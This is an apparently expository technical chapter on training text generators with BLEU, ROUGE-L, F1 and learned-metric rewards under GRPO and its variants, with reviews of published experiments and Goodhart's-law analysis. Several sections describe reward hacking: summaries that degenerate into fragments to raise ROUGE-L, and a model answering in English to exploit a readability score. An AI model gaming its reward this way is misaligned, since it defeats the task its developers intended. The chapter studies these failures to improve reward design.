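Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, tiny differences in an overlap metric can count as much as large ones. Four replies with BLEU scores of 0, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4 get advantages of −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41, and so do four replies with scores of 0, 0.0002, 0.0002 and 0.0004. This can happen even when the scores differ only because of a smoothing constant. If all the scores are exactly equal, the advantages are zero and the group has no effect beyond the KL penalty.

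The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the general form of this bias, which gives extra weight to prompts whose replies vary little in score. It mentions a proposal to stop dividing by the standard deviation, but notes that this would give less weight to rare successes, which may be the most useful examples. When a model solves a problem only once in 16 attempts, the correct answer has an advantage of 3.87 with the division and 0.94 without it.

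### Why Google replaced BLEU with GLEU

Even a well-designed algorithm needs scores that distinguish better replies from worse ones, and BLEU often fails to do this for single sentences. *Beyond BLEU* (Wieting et al., 2019) points out that BLEU gives no credit for synonyms, so a model's score doesn't rise as its output gets closer to the right meaning in different words. Many candidates also have the same number of matches and therefore the same score. When Wieting and colleagues compared pairs of candidate translations of the same German sentence, about 15% of the pairs tied on BLEU, compared with 1% on a metric based on similarity of meaning.

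Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016), in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, used a replacement that they called GLEU. It counts all the matching runs of one to four tokens together. Dividing this count by the total number of such runs in the output gives a precision, and dividing it by the total in the reference gives a recall. GLEU is the smaller of the two:

$$\text{GLEU}=\min\left(\frac{\text{matching n-grams}}{\text{n-grams in output}},\ \frac{\text{matching n-grams}}{\text{n-grams in reference}}\right)$$

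For reply B to the cinema invitation, the matches counted earlier for BLEU add up to 19. The reply contains 26 n-grams and the reference 30, so GLEU is 19/30.

| | BLEU-4 | GLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Reply A (sensible, accepts) | 0 | 0 |
| Reply B (reverses the meaning) | 0.624 | 0.633 |
| Reply C (reference in reverse order) | 0 | 0.300 |
| "let's do something active" | 0.287 | 0.333 |
| The same, plus "film film film" | 0.309 | 0.333 |

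GLEU adds up matches, whereas BLEU multiplies precisions, so a reply that matches only single words can still score above 0. GLEU therefore needs no smoothing constant, and a model can improve its score gradually. The recall penalises short replies, and adding three useless words no longer raises the score. But GLEU still gives 0 to the sensible acceptance, and because it adds up matches, it gives 0.3 to gibberish. According to Wu and colleagues, GLEU agrees well with BLEU over a whole test set. That makes it a better way to train for BLEU, but not necessarily a better measure of quality.

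### Google's translation system

Wu and colleagues first trained their network on 36 million English–French sentence pairs in the ordinary way, which took about six days on 96 graphics processors. They then spent about three days refining it with GLEU as the reward. For each sentence, they used the average score of 15 sampled translations as the baseline. They also kept the ordinary training objective during refinement, with a weight of 0.017.

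Refinement raised BLEU for English–French from 38.95 to 39.92, on a scale of 0 to 100. For English–German, BLEU rose by about 0.4 on the data used to monitor training but fell slightly on the test set, from 24.67 to 24.60. Wu and colleagues then combined eight English–French models into one system, before and after refinement, and asked people fluent in both languages to rate 500 translations from 0 to 6.

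| English–French | BLEU | Human rating (0–6) |
|---|---|---|
| Older phrase-based system | 37.0 | 3.87 |
| Neural system before refinement | 40.35 | 4.46 |
| Neural system after refinement | 41.16 | 4.44 |
| Human translation | – | 4.82 |

Moving from the older system to the neural one raised BLEU by 3.35 points and the human rating by 0.59. At the same ratio, the BLEU gain from refinement would have raised the rating by about 0.14, but the rating fell by 0.02. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the raters could have missed such a small improvement with only 500 sentences. They also suggest that BLEU may not match what people value, and they left refinement out of their later tests on Google's own data.

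Part of the gain seems to have come from more complete translations. Unrefined models tended to leave things out, and Wu and colleagues had a separate fix for this, two adjustments to how the system searches for the best translation. On the monitoring data, these adjustments added 1.1 points of BLEU to the unrefined model but only 0.2 to the refined one, evidently because refinement had already corrected some of the same omissions. More complete translations are a real improvement, but Google could get much of that improvement by adjusting the search instead of training on BLEU or GLEU.

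Wieting and colleagues found similar results for smaller systems. They translated Czech, German, Russian and Turkish into English and compared ordinary training with further training on a reward. One reward was smoothed BLEU. The other, SIMILE, averages the numerical vectors for the word pieces in the translation, does the same for the reference, and measures how closely the two averages point in the same direction. With each reward, they also continued some ordinary training. For each language, translators rated translations of 200 sentences from 0 to 5 for how well they conveyed the reference's meaning.

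| Into English from | BLEU before | BLEU after BLEU reward | Human rating before | After BLEU reward | After SIMILE reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 17.02 | 17.38 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 1.02 |
| German | 27.52 | 27.92 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Russian | 17.92 | 17.97 | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.31 |
| Turkish | 14.47 | 15.10 | 0.98 | 1.03 | 0.78 |

Training on BLEU raised BLEU for all four languages, but the average human rating fell for three of them. Wieting and colleagues don't report any of these falls as statistically significant, and the systems were poor to begin with. A rating of 1 means the translation has the right topic but the wrong meaning.

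Training on SIMILE raised BLEU more than training on BLEU itself did for every language, reaching 28.56 for German. A different reward shouldn't produce a higher BLEU unless BLEU is a poor guide for training, however well it measures quality. The ties between candidates also suggest this. However, an early version of SIMILE led the model to write long sentences with repeated words. A penalty for excess length then made it favour short ones, so the final version penalises any difference from the reference's length.

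### Does the reward matter at all?

Small gains in BLEU led some researchers to suspect that the reward had little effect. Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019), in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, trained a German–English system with BLEU as the reward, and its BLEU rose from 30.31 to 30.73. They then repeated the training with a reward of 1 for everything the model wrote, and BLEU rose to 30.72.

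Training can raise BLEU without teaching a model anything about translation, because the model learns from its own samples. Suppose it gives two words a 50% chance each and gets a reward of 1 whichever it picks. Without a baseline, training makes the word it picked more likely, so the model is more likely to pick that word again. The parameter updates cancel out on average, but each one makes the probabilities more lopsided. Choshen and colleagues call this the peakiness effect. In their real system, entropy, which measures how spread out the word probabilities are, fell from 3.45 to 2.82. A model with lower entropy picks unlikely words less often, which can raise BLEU.

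They also simulated how long it takes to teach a model the right word. The simulated model chose from 30,715 word pieces, with a reward of 2 for the right one, 1 for the ten that were most likely at the start, and 0 for the rest. Within 100,000 steps, the right word reached first place only if it had started in second. If it had started below fourth place, its probability hardly rose even after a million steps, because the model almost never chose it. In the real system, when the model's first choice was wrong, the right word was in fourth place or lower about half the time.

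Kiegeland and Kreutzer challenged these conclusions two years later. They trained German–English models, some of which had already learned from the same sentences in ordinary training. The others had learned from a different collection and so had more to gain. The table shows BLEU on the test set.

| Reward | Familiar material | New material |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 34.12 | 20.35 |
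| Always 1 | 34.13 | 20.35 |
| BLEU | 34.24 | 22.62 |
| BLEU minus a running average | 34.40 | 24.53 |
| BLEU, comparing five samples | 34.68 | 27.08 |

When the models were trained again on data they had already seen, no reward made much difference. This may explain what Choshen and colleagues saw, since they had also reused the data from ordinary training. On new material, BLEU rewards raised the score by up to 6.7 points, while a constant reward didn't raise it. The constant reward sharpened the probabilities more than the BLEU reward did, so sharpening alone can't account for the gains. Kiegeland and Kreutzer also found that comparing samples, or subtracting the average reward, helped a lot. A model trained this way can learn to avoid bad translations as well as to repeat good ones.

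The reply's main point, that rewards can change what a model learns, is convincing. GRPO also subtracts the group's average reward, so a constant reward provides no learning signal. But neither research team asked people to judge the translations. A training method that can add 6.7 points of BLEU can also exploit BLEU's faults, and a general-purpose chatbot trained to match the replies in a dialogue dataset is probably closer to the second column of the table than the first.

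### A learned metric as the reward

If BLEU is the problem, a metric that agrees better with human judgments should make a better reward. Shu, Yoo and Ha (2021), in *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics*, tried this with BLEURT, a neural network trained partly on human ratings of translations. They had the system produce ten candidates for each sentence and trained it to raise the probability of the one the metric scored highest relative to the one it scored lowest, instead of using policy gradient.

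| BLEU, into English from | Before | After smoothed BLEU reward | After BLEURT reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 30.21 | 30.98 | 28.94 |
| Romanian | 34.11 | 34.47 | 34.17 |
| Russian | 34.20 | 35.11 | 33.07 |
| Japanese | 28.81 | 28.92 | 20.75 |

The BLEURT reward raised BLEURT scores by more than 10% in all four languages but lowered BLEU in three. Shu and colleagues asked raters to compare German, Russian and Japanese translations on adequacy (whether the meaning is relevant), fluency, and coverage (how much of the original meaning survives). The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which most raters preferred the trained model, then the percentage in which most preferred the original. The rest were mostly ties.

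| Trained model against the original | Adequacy | Fluency | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEURT reward, German | 21–19 | 17–20 | 23–12 |
| BLEU reward, German | 29–7 | 23–7 | 23–9 |
| BLEURT reward, three languages | 24–22 | 21–21 | 23–17 |
| BLEU reward, three languages | 26–16 | 21–17 | 22–16 |

For German, raters found better coverage after training on BLEURT, even though BLEU had fallen by more than a point. Shu and colleagues conclude that training on a metric is worthwhile if the metric reflects human preferences. Their results show that a fall in BLEU needn't mean worse translations. But raters also preferred the BLEU-trained system to the original, by a wider margin on adequacy than for the BLEURT-trained system, which suggests that BLEU was a useful reward too. When raters compared the two trained systems directly, BLEURT was ahead by 27 to 23 on adequacy and 25 to 22 on coverage,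 and level on fluency.

None of this is strong evidence, since each pair of systems was compared only 50 times in each language. The German result for coverage comes to roughly 11 wins and 6 losses, which could easily be chance. The raters also mostly judged the translations against a reference rather than the original sentence, which may favour systems trained to match references.

Shu and colleagues examined 40 translations whose BLEURT had risen sharply while BLEU fell. They judged 25 to be better than before, 10 about the same and 5 worse. Many of the better ones used words closer in meaning to the reference. The researchers also found an example of BLEURT's faults, where it gave considerably different scores to two translations that were identical except for a wrong surname.

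### Summaries trained on ROUGE-L

The clearest example of damage from an overlap reward is in summarisation. In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) trained a network to summarise news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. They started with ordinary training on about 287,000 articles, then continued either with ROUGE-L as the only reward or with a mixture of the reward and ordinary training. The reward made a sampled summary more likely only if it scored higher than a baseline, the summary that the model writes when it always picks the most likely next word.

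For 100 articles, five raters then scored each summary from 1 to 10 for readability and for how well it captured the important points. In the table, ROUGE-1 counts matching words and ROUGE-2 counts matching word pairs.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 38.30 | 14.81 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L only | 41.16 | 15.75 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
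| Mixed | 39.87 | 15.82 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

Training on ROUGE-L alone produced the highest ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores but the least readable summaries. People also rated the summaries as less relevant, so the problem wasn't only clumsy prose. The most common fault was a string of fragments at the end. One summary of a motor-racing story starts well but deteriorates into "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races. . The race. To lead 2,000 laps." That summary scored 50.00 on ROUGE-1, compared with 41.58 for the summary from ordinary training.

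The earlier calculation for F1 suggests a reason. When ROUGE-L is about 0.39, adding a fragment raises the score on average if its words have more than about a 20% chance, half the current score, of extending the match. Many reference summaries are about 50 words long, and common words like "in" and "the" could often have a higher chance than that. Paulus and colleagues also tried ROUGE-2 as the reward, and the summaries then almost always reached the maximum length and often stopped mid-sentence.

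Mixed training fixed the readability problem, and people rated its summaries slightly above those from ordinary training. It kept only about 40% of the ROUGE-L gain from training on the metric alone. On New York Times articles, the mixture scored almost as high on ROUGE-L as training on the metric alone (43.10 against 43.27), though Paulus and colleagues report no human ratings there. The ordinary training mattered a great deal in this experiment because it discouraged the model from writing sentences no journalist would write. The paper's abstract reports the ROUGE-1 score of 41.16 and the favourable human ratings in consecutive sentences, without making clear that the score belongs to the model that people rated worst.

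### Choosing the summary with the highest ROUGE

Stiennon and colleagues tested how far one can optimize summaries for ROUGE before people stop liking them. They had a model with 1.3 billion parameters write up to 2,048 summaries of a Reddit post and kept the one with the highest ROUGE, which is simpler than training the model. They also selected summaries this way using reward models trained on people's choices between summaries. Raters then compared the selected summaries with human-written ones.

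When summaries were selected by ROUGE, quality peaked after less selection than with any of the reward models, and at a substantially lower level. Further selection made the summaries worse. This over-optimisation happened without any change to the model. All the summaries came from the same system, and its outputs already included the bad ones that scored highly on ROUGE.

Choosing the best of *N* candidates moves the output away from the original model by a KL divergence of log *N* − (*N* − 1)/*N*, or about 2.0 for 20 candidates and 6.6 for 2,048. Training can move it much further, and one model that Stiennon and colleagues trained against an early reward model reached 250. Light training improved the summaries, but with heavy training the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with people's preferences. Learned rewards therefore fail too, though in the selection test they failed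 after more optimization than ROUGE did.

ROUGE also became less informative as the summaries improved. When people compared two summaries from a model with only ordinary training, they preferred the one with the higher ROUGE score about 57% of the time. For summaries from a model trained on human preferences, this fell to about 50%, no better than chance. The preference-trained models had slightly lower ROUGE scores than the ordinary ones. Yet people preferred summaries from the 1.3-billion-parameter preference-trained model to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for an ordinary model more than five times its size.

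Stiennon and colleagues selected summaries by ROUGE rather than training a model on it, so their evidence about training is indirect. With reward models, they found that selection and training gave summaries of similar quality at the same average reward, so selection is a reasonable stand-in for training. They also cite a 2019 experiment by Böhm and colleagues, in which people preferred summaries from a model trained on a learned reward to summaries from one trained on ROUGE.

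### A success in grammar correction

An overlap reward worked better for Sakaguchi, Post and Van Durme (2017), in *Grammatical Error Correction with Neural Reinforcement Learning*. Their system rewrites sentences by learners of English. The reward was also called GLEU, but it isn't the metric that Google used. This GLEU resembles BLEU, except that it subtracts credit for any word sequence that the system has copied from the learner's sentence but the reference has changed:

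$$p'_n=\frac{N(H,R)-\big[N(H,S)-N(H,S,R)\big]}{N(H)}$$

*H* is the system's output, *R* the reference and *S* the learner's sentence. *N* is the number of n-grams that the listed texts share. If a learner writes "use there idea" and the reference has "their", leaving "there" in place lowers the reward more than replacing it with another wrong word. The reward therefore specifically penalizes overlooking a mistake, which is the failure that matters in this task.

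Sakaguchi and colleagues trained one model for 900,000 ordinary updates. They trained another for 600,000 ordinary updates and then 600,000 with the reward, drawing 20 samples per sentence and using their average score as the baseline. People ranked corrections from several systems for 200 test sentences, and a statistical method converted the rankings into one score per system.

| Test set | GLEU | Human score |
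|---|---|---|
| Learners' original sentences | 40.54 | −0.760 |
| Ordinary training | 52.75 | −0.110 |
| Training with GLEU as reward | 53.98 | 0.111 |
| Human corrections | 62.37 | 1.565 |

GLEU and the human score both rose, including on a separate set of 200 sentences. The improvement closes about 13% of the gap between the ordinary model and human correctors. The comparison isn't perfectly fair because the rewarded model had a third more updates in total. But Sakaguchi and colleagues picked the best version of each model on separate data, so the extra training probably explains little of the improvement.

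Grammar correction suits an overlap metric unusually well. A learner's sentence already contains most of the words a good correction needs, and each test sentence has four references to cover different ways of fixing it. Sakaguchi and colleagues also had prior evidence that native speakers preferred this metric to others for the task. Even so, the reward did not detect some changes of meaning. One learner wrote about fish "firming", presumably meaning farming, and the trained system changed the subject of the sentence to "fish shops".

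### How much of this applies to dialogue

Replying to a message is very different from correcting a sentence, because a message can have many good replies. A reward based on a single recorded reply pushes the model towards that reply or, when the model can't predict it, towards words that are likely to match anyway. Translation and summarisation fall somewhere in between.

Added fragments could be a bigger problem in chat than in Paulus and colleagues' summaries, because chatbots usually get lower overlap scores, so adding even a less common word can raise the score. Mixed training or a KL penalty should keep a chatbot from adding such words as loose fragments. Neither would do much to discourage a fluent, common reply such as "I don't know what you mean", because the starting model and the people in its training data already use it.

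Models also exploited their rewards in the dialogue experiments described earlier, but those rewards were trained metrics and an LLM judge. LAPDOG used overlap metrics as a reward, but it combined three of them, so its results can't show the effect of any one alone.

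## What a weighted sum of overlap metrics rewards

A weighted sum of BLEU, ROUGE-L and F1 gives less credit to text that exploits only one of them, such as a scrambled sentence, than that metric alone would. It doesn't correct the errors that all three share, including the most serious ones in dialogue. The weights can also be misleading, because a metric whose scores vary a lot among replies has more influence than an equally weighted one whose scores barely vary.

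### The three replies again

The composite reward for a reply *y* is

$$r(y)=w_1\,\text{BLEU}(y)+w_2\,\text{ROUGE-L}(y)+w_3\,F_1(y)$$

With each weight set to 1/3, the replies to the cinema invitation score as follows.

| | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-L | F1 | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply A (sensible, accepts) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reply B (reverses the meaning) | 0.624 | 0.824 | 0.824 | 0.757 |
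| Reply C (reference in reverse order) | 0 | 0.111 | 1.0 | 0.370 |

The weighted sum improves on F1 alone, which would rank the gibberish (C) first. It puts C well below the muddled near-copy (B), but still scores both above the sensible acceptance (A). If these three replies made up a GRPO group, their advantages would be −1.22 for A, 1.23 for B and −0.02 for C, so training would make B more likely and A less likely.

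Changing the weights wouldn't raise A's score, because A scores 0 on every part. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) distinguishes three ways a proxy reward can go wrong. It can have the right parts with the wrong weights, measure a concept by the wrong thing, or cover too narrow a domain. Better weights fix only the first problem. A weighted sum of overlap metrics also has the second, because it uses shared words to measure whether a reply is good, and the third, because it scores each reply without the rest of the conversation.

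Adding a different kind of score could put A first, but only if that score had a large weight. Suppose a perfect judge gives A a score of 1 and the other two 0. If the judge's score has weight *v* and the overlap average has weight 1 − *v*, A gets *v* and B gets 0.757(1 − *v*), so A scores higher only when *v* is above 0.43. With a weight of 0.2, B would still score 0.61 and A only 0.2.

### When averaging helps

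The usual argument for combining metrics is that their errors cancel. A simple model shows how far this goes. Let each metric *M*ᵢ be the sum of a reply's true quality *Q*, an error *S* that all the metrics share, and an error *E*ᵢ of its own:

$$M_i=Q+S+E_i$$

Suppose these are all independent and each has a variance of 1. Averaging *k* metrics leaves *Q* and *S* untouched and shrinks the variance of the separate errors to 1/*k*, so the average's correlation with quality is

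$$\text{Corr}(\bar M,Q)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{2+1/k}}$$

The table compares this with metrics that are just as accurate individually but share no error.

| Metrics averaged | Half of the error shared | No error shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| No limit | 0.71 | 1.00 |

When the metrics share error, going from one to three raises the correlation from 0.58 to 0.65, and adding more metrics like these can never raise it above 0.71. Averaging just one of them with a single equally accurate score whose errors are unrelated to that metric's is enough to reach 0.71.

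The model overstates how well overlap metrics track quality, since their correlations with human ratings of single chat replies are mostly between 0 and 0.35. It also shows why agreement between metrics is weak evidence of quality. Any two metrics in the model have a correlation of 0.67, but half of that correlation comes from shared error.

BLEU, ROUGE-L and F1 probably share most of their error, because they compare the same words with the same reference. All three underrate a good reply that is worded differently from the reference. ROUGE-L and F1 are especially close, since their balanced forms differ only in that ROUGE-L takes word order into account. Reply B gets the same score on both, so a sum with equal weights counts that score twice.

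The errors that BLEU, ROUGE-L and F1 don't share mostly concern word order and length. Averaging the metrics reduces these errors but doesn't necessarily remove them. For example, when "yes" and "no" are equally likely answers, the hedge "yes no" scores 0.61 on an equal average of the three, compared with 0.5 for a plain "yes", because F1 and ROUGE-L reward the hedge even though single-word BLEU doesn't.

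### Weights and spread

Each metric's influence on a composite reward is roughly its weight multiplied by the standard deviation of its scores among the replies being compared, so the weights alone don't determine how much each metric matters.

This matters for overlap metrics because BLEU-4 is usually very small in chat. In the published DailyDialog training runs described in the next section, BLEU moved by about 0.001 while ROUGE-L moved by about 0.02. These are changes in averages during training, not spreads within one group of replies. If the spreads have a similar ratio, BLEU would need about twenty times ROUGE-L's weight to have equal influence.

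Mismatched scales can cause the opposite problem. Some programs report BLEU from 0 to 100 and the other scores from 0 to 1, so adding the scores directly multiplies BLEU's weight by a hundred.

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, worked out what this means for GRPO. The usual method adds the weighted scores first and normalises only the total, whose standard deviation is σ. In a large group, the correlation between one part *R*ᵢ, with standard deviation σᵢ, and the resulting advantage *A* is

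$$\text{Corr}(R_i,A)=\frac{\sigma_i^2+\sum_{j\neq i}\text{Cov}(R_i,R_j)}{\sigma_i\,\sigma}$$

If the weighted rewards are uncorrelated, the correlation of each with the advantage is σᵢ/σ, where σᵢ is the standard deviation of that weighted reward and σ is the standard deviation of their sum. Two weighted rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5 then have correlations of 0.20 and 0.98 with the advantage. For standard deviations of 0.001 and 0.02, the correlations are 0.05 and almost 1.

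In practice, BLEU and ROUGE-L are correlated, so BLEU's figure would be higher, close to its correlation with ROUGE-L. Training would raise BLEU mainly when that also raised ROUGE-L, and when the two metrics ranked replies differently, ROUGE-L would almost always determine which reply scored higher. That defeats the purpose of including BLEU, which was to catch replies that the other metrics overrate.

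Dividing by σ neither creates nor corrects this imbalance, since it changes all the advantages in a group by the same factor. In a simulation with three rewards of very different variability, Ichihara and colleagues found that GRPO learned the less variable ones slowly or not at all, with or without the division.

### Normalising each score separately

MO-GRPO normalises each part within the group before adding:

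$$A^{\text{MO}}=\sum_{i=1}^{K}\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R_i)}{\text{std}(R_i)}$$

With *K* uncorrelated rewards, each now has a correlation of 1/√*K* with the advantage. For two rewards this is 0.71, whatever their original spreads. Rescaling BLEU from 0–1 to 0–100 also no longer matters.

Ichihara and colleagues tested this on translation into easily readable Japanese. The rewards were BLEURT, a neural metric of translation quality, and an automatic readability score, which varied more. As a separate check, they had GPT-4o-mini compare each trained model's translations with the original model's.

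| | BLEURT | Readability | Preferred to original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarashina, before training | 0.66 | 0.70 | – |
| Sarashina, GRPO | 0.62 | 0.86 | 66.0% |
| Sarashina, MO-GRPO | 0.69 | 0.76 | 76.8% |
| Llama, before training | 0.65 | 0.67 | – |
| Llama, GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| Llama, MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |

GRPO increased readability but lowered translation quality for both models. The Llama model sometimes even answered in English, which the Japanese readability formula scored as very easy. Similarly, in Chinese, the share of outputs in another language rose from 14.7% to 68.7% with GRPO but fell to 5.6% with MO-GRPO.

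Part of the problem was a fault in the readability score. Adding a penalty for text that wasn't Chinese reduced the share to 1.2% with GRPO and 0.6% with MO-GRPO, and the judge then rated the two similarly (71.5% and 74.0%). Fixing this obvious loophole produced most of the improvement, and normalisation helped most when the loophole remained.

In another test, the rewards conflicted, and MO-GRPO barely changed either score. Ichihara and colleagues consider this the right outcome, but it could equally mean that the model had learned very little.

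Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, normalise each reward separately in the same way, then normalise again over the whole training batch. They point out that the advantage GRPO assigns to a reply doesn't show how many goals the reply achieves. Suppose there are two yes/no rewards and two replies to a prompt, one of which earns nothing. GRPO gives the other reply the same advantage whether it earns one reward or both, whereas GDPO doubles the advantage if it earns both.

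A related argument for separate normalisation is that it distinguishes replies with the same total reward. *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on image captions, points out that GRPO treats these replies identically even if one is strong on the first reward and the other on the second. But separate normalisation is also a weighted sum, with weights that depend on how much each reward varies within the group, so it breaks some ties and creates others. An example in GDPO unintentionally shows this. Three replies each earn exactly one of two yes/no rewards, and the paper predicts non-zero advantages. But each reply's two normalised scores are equal and opposite, so with equal weights they add up to zero.

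*CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) changes only the divisor. The variance of a total is the sum of all the variances and covariances of its parts, so one reward on a large scale can dominate it. In the paper's example, a single reward accounts for 91% of the variance of a three-part total. CorrGRPO replaces the covariances with correlations, which don't depend on scale. Within a group, this multiplies every advantage by the same number, so it changes how strongly each prompt affects training but not the order of the replies. It therefore can't give BLEU more influence over which reply ranks highest. On four programming benchmarks, the method raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average score to 51.5%, compared with 47.3% for GRPO and 48.9% for GDPO.

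Normalising every part also has a drawback, because GRPO then magnifies tiny differences in each score separately. A trivial difference in BLEU could count as much as a large difference in F1. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that, other things equal, the minimum noise in the training update is inversely proportional to the variance of a prompt's total reward. The same should apply to a single part of the reward.

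Practical experience is mixed. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a summary of a team's training logs, lists four variants of GDPO, none of which beat the team's existing method. According to the logs, two failed because of dilution, in which minor rewards drowned out the one for correct answers. One of the other runs crashed or became unstable, and another ran out of memory, so this is weak evidence against the method in general. It does illustrate a limit acknowledged by Ichihara and colleagues, that equal influence is desirable only if the parts are equally important and equally reliable.

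Reply A would still rank last if GRPO normalised each metric separately, because it scores no higher than B or C on any metric. The average advantages would be −0.99 for A, 1.10 for B and −0.12 for C.

### Sums, minimums and thresholds

In a weighted sum, a gain in one metric offsets a loss of the same weighted size in another. A reply that scores 0.9 on one metric and 0.1 on another has the same average as a reply that scores 0.5 on both. The harmonic mean, which F1 uses to combine precision and recall, is 0.18 for the uneven reply and 0.5 for the even one. The minimum is stricter still, because raising the higher score doesn't increase it.

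Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to combine the scores of five reward models: taking the mean, taking the minimum, and subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean. The third penalises replies that the models disagree about. The researchers used a larger reward model in place of human judgement and deliberately mislabelled a quarter of the training comparisons.

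Choosing the best of up to 12,500 replies by the mean of the five models' scores eventually lowered quality, but choosing by the minimum score or with the variance penalty did not. In reinforcement learning, these two methods reduced over-optimisation but needed a small KL penalty to prevent it. They helped because a bad reply gets a high minimum only if all five models score it too highly, while one very wrong model can raise the mean.

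The table applies these rules to the three replies, with unsmoothed BLEU-4.

| | Mean | Harmonic mean | Minimum | Mean minus twice the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply A (sensible) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reply B (reverses the meaning) | 0.757 | 0.744 | 0.624 | 0.739 |
| Reply C (gibberish) | 0.370 | 0 | 0 | −0.030 |

All three alternatives deal with C, because the metrics disagree about it, but they do little about B, which all three metrics overrate. Any rule that never lowers the reward when a score rises must rank B at least as high as A. The variance penalty can lower the reward when a score rises, but it would have to be more than 80 times the variance to put B below A.

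The minimum and the harmonic mean also depend on scale. Balanced ROUGE-L never exceeds F1, so F1 can never be the sole lowest score. BLEU-4 is usually the lowest, so the minimum of the three is usually BLEU-4, including its many zeros. In a harmonic mean of two scores *a* and *b*, a small gain in *a* raises the mean (*b*/*a*)² times as much as the same gain in *b*. If BLEU is 0.02 and F1 is 0.2, a small gain in BLEU counts a hundred times as much as the same gain in F1. A harmonic mean can therefore depend almost entirely on BLEU, which a sum tends to neglect.

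Setting a threshold for each metric offers more control than weights do. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) trained a small chatbot on DailyDialog with two rewards. One was METEOR, an overlap metric that also matches synonyms, and the other measured whether the reply had the same intent as the reference, such as asking a question. As each score rose, a separate measure of quality first improved and then got worse. That measure was an average of other automatic metrics, so human judges might place the turning points elsewhere.

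The best combination of the two scores also differed from the turning points found by training on each one alone. Moskovitz and colleagues attribute this to correlation between the scores, and they address it by giving each score a target. In one version, a score's weight rises while its average is below the target and falls while the average is above it, and the weight can become negative. Setting the targets still requires a trusted measure of quality.

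*Auto-Weighted Group Relative Preference Optimization for Multi-Objective Text Generation Tasks* (Ichihara and Jinnai, 2025) also adjusts the weights during training, but according to how fast each score is rising.

A threshold can instead make one reward conditional on another. Liu, Dong and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems in at most 4,000 tokens. Keeping answers short was much easier than getting them right, so the model quickly learned to do it regardless of the weights. Cutting the weight for length from 1 to 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers on AIME, a difficult mathematics test, by at most about one percentage point. When they gave the length reward only to correct answers, accuracy on AIME with GDPO rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, but the share of overlong answers also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%.

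The same design could work in dialogue. A reply would get 1 point if it makes sense in the conversation, and its overlap score would count only if it passes that test. With a perfect test, A gets 1 and B and C get 0. Overlap then affects only the ranking of sensible replies. Training would still reinforce any bad replies that pass the test, so the reward would depend heavily on how good the test is.

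### When quality rises too little, and when it falls

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Quality may then rise by less than the score, so that training is less useful than it looks, or it may fall while the score rises, so that training makes the model worse.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) identifies four mechanisms. The simplest, regressional Goodhart, occurs whenever a score contains random error. Replies with very high scores tend to be good, but they also tend to have benefited from that error, so their quality is lower than their scores suggest.

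Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for this. If the error *Z* is independent of quality *Q* and both are normally distributed, the expected quality at a score *m* is

$$\mathbb{E}[Q\mid M=m]=\mathbb{E}[Q]+\big(m-\mathbb{E}[Q]-\mathbb{E}[Z]\big)\,\frac{\text{Var}(Q)}{\text{Var}(Q)+\text{Var}(Z)}$$

In the shared-error model, choosing replies that score one point higher raises their expected quality by 0.33 points with a single metric, 0.43 with the average of three, and at most 0.5 however many metrics are averaged. Averaging reduces the gap between the gain in score and the gain in quality, but cannot remove the part caused by the shared error. With errors of this kind, a higher score always means higher expected quality.

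But quality did fall in Gao and colleagues' own experiments. They trained reward models to imitate a larger one, which stood in for people, and then optimised replies against the imitations. When they chose the best of many replies, true quality followed *d*(α − β*d*), where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. Quality rises until *d* reaches α/(2β) and then declines. Gao and colleagues note that either the errors were less well behaved than assumed or another kind of Goodhart's law was at work.

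Correlation between error and quality isn't enough to explain such a turning point. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) extends the calculation to normally distributed errors that depend on quality. The resulting formula implies that quality declines only if the metric was negatively correlated with quality from the start. So if a metric passes validation and later does harm, its relationship with quality must change as the score rises.

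The other three mechanisms describe how that can happen. In extremal Goodhart, optimisation reaches unusual cases where the old relationship no longer holds. Summaries that end in a string of fragments are an example, because nobody had checked ROUGE-L on text like that. In causal Goodhart, someone changes the measure without changing what made it informative. On-topic replies tend to share words with the reference, but adding common words to a reply doesn't make it more relevant. Adversarial Goodhart involves another party with its own aims, such as a competitor who enters a word list to win a leaderboard.

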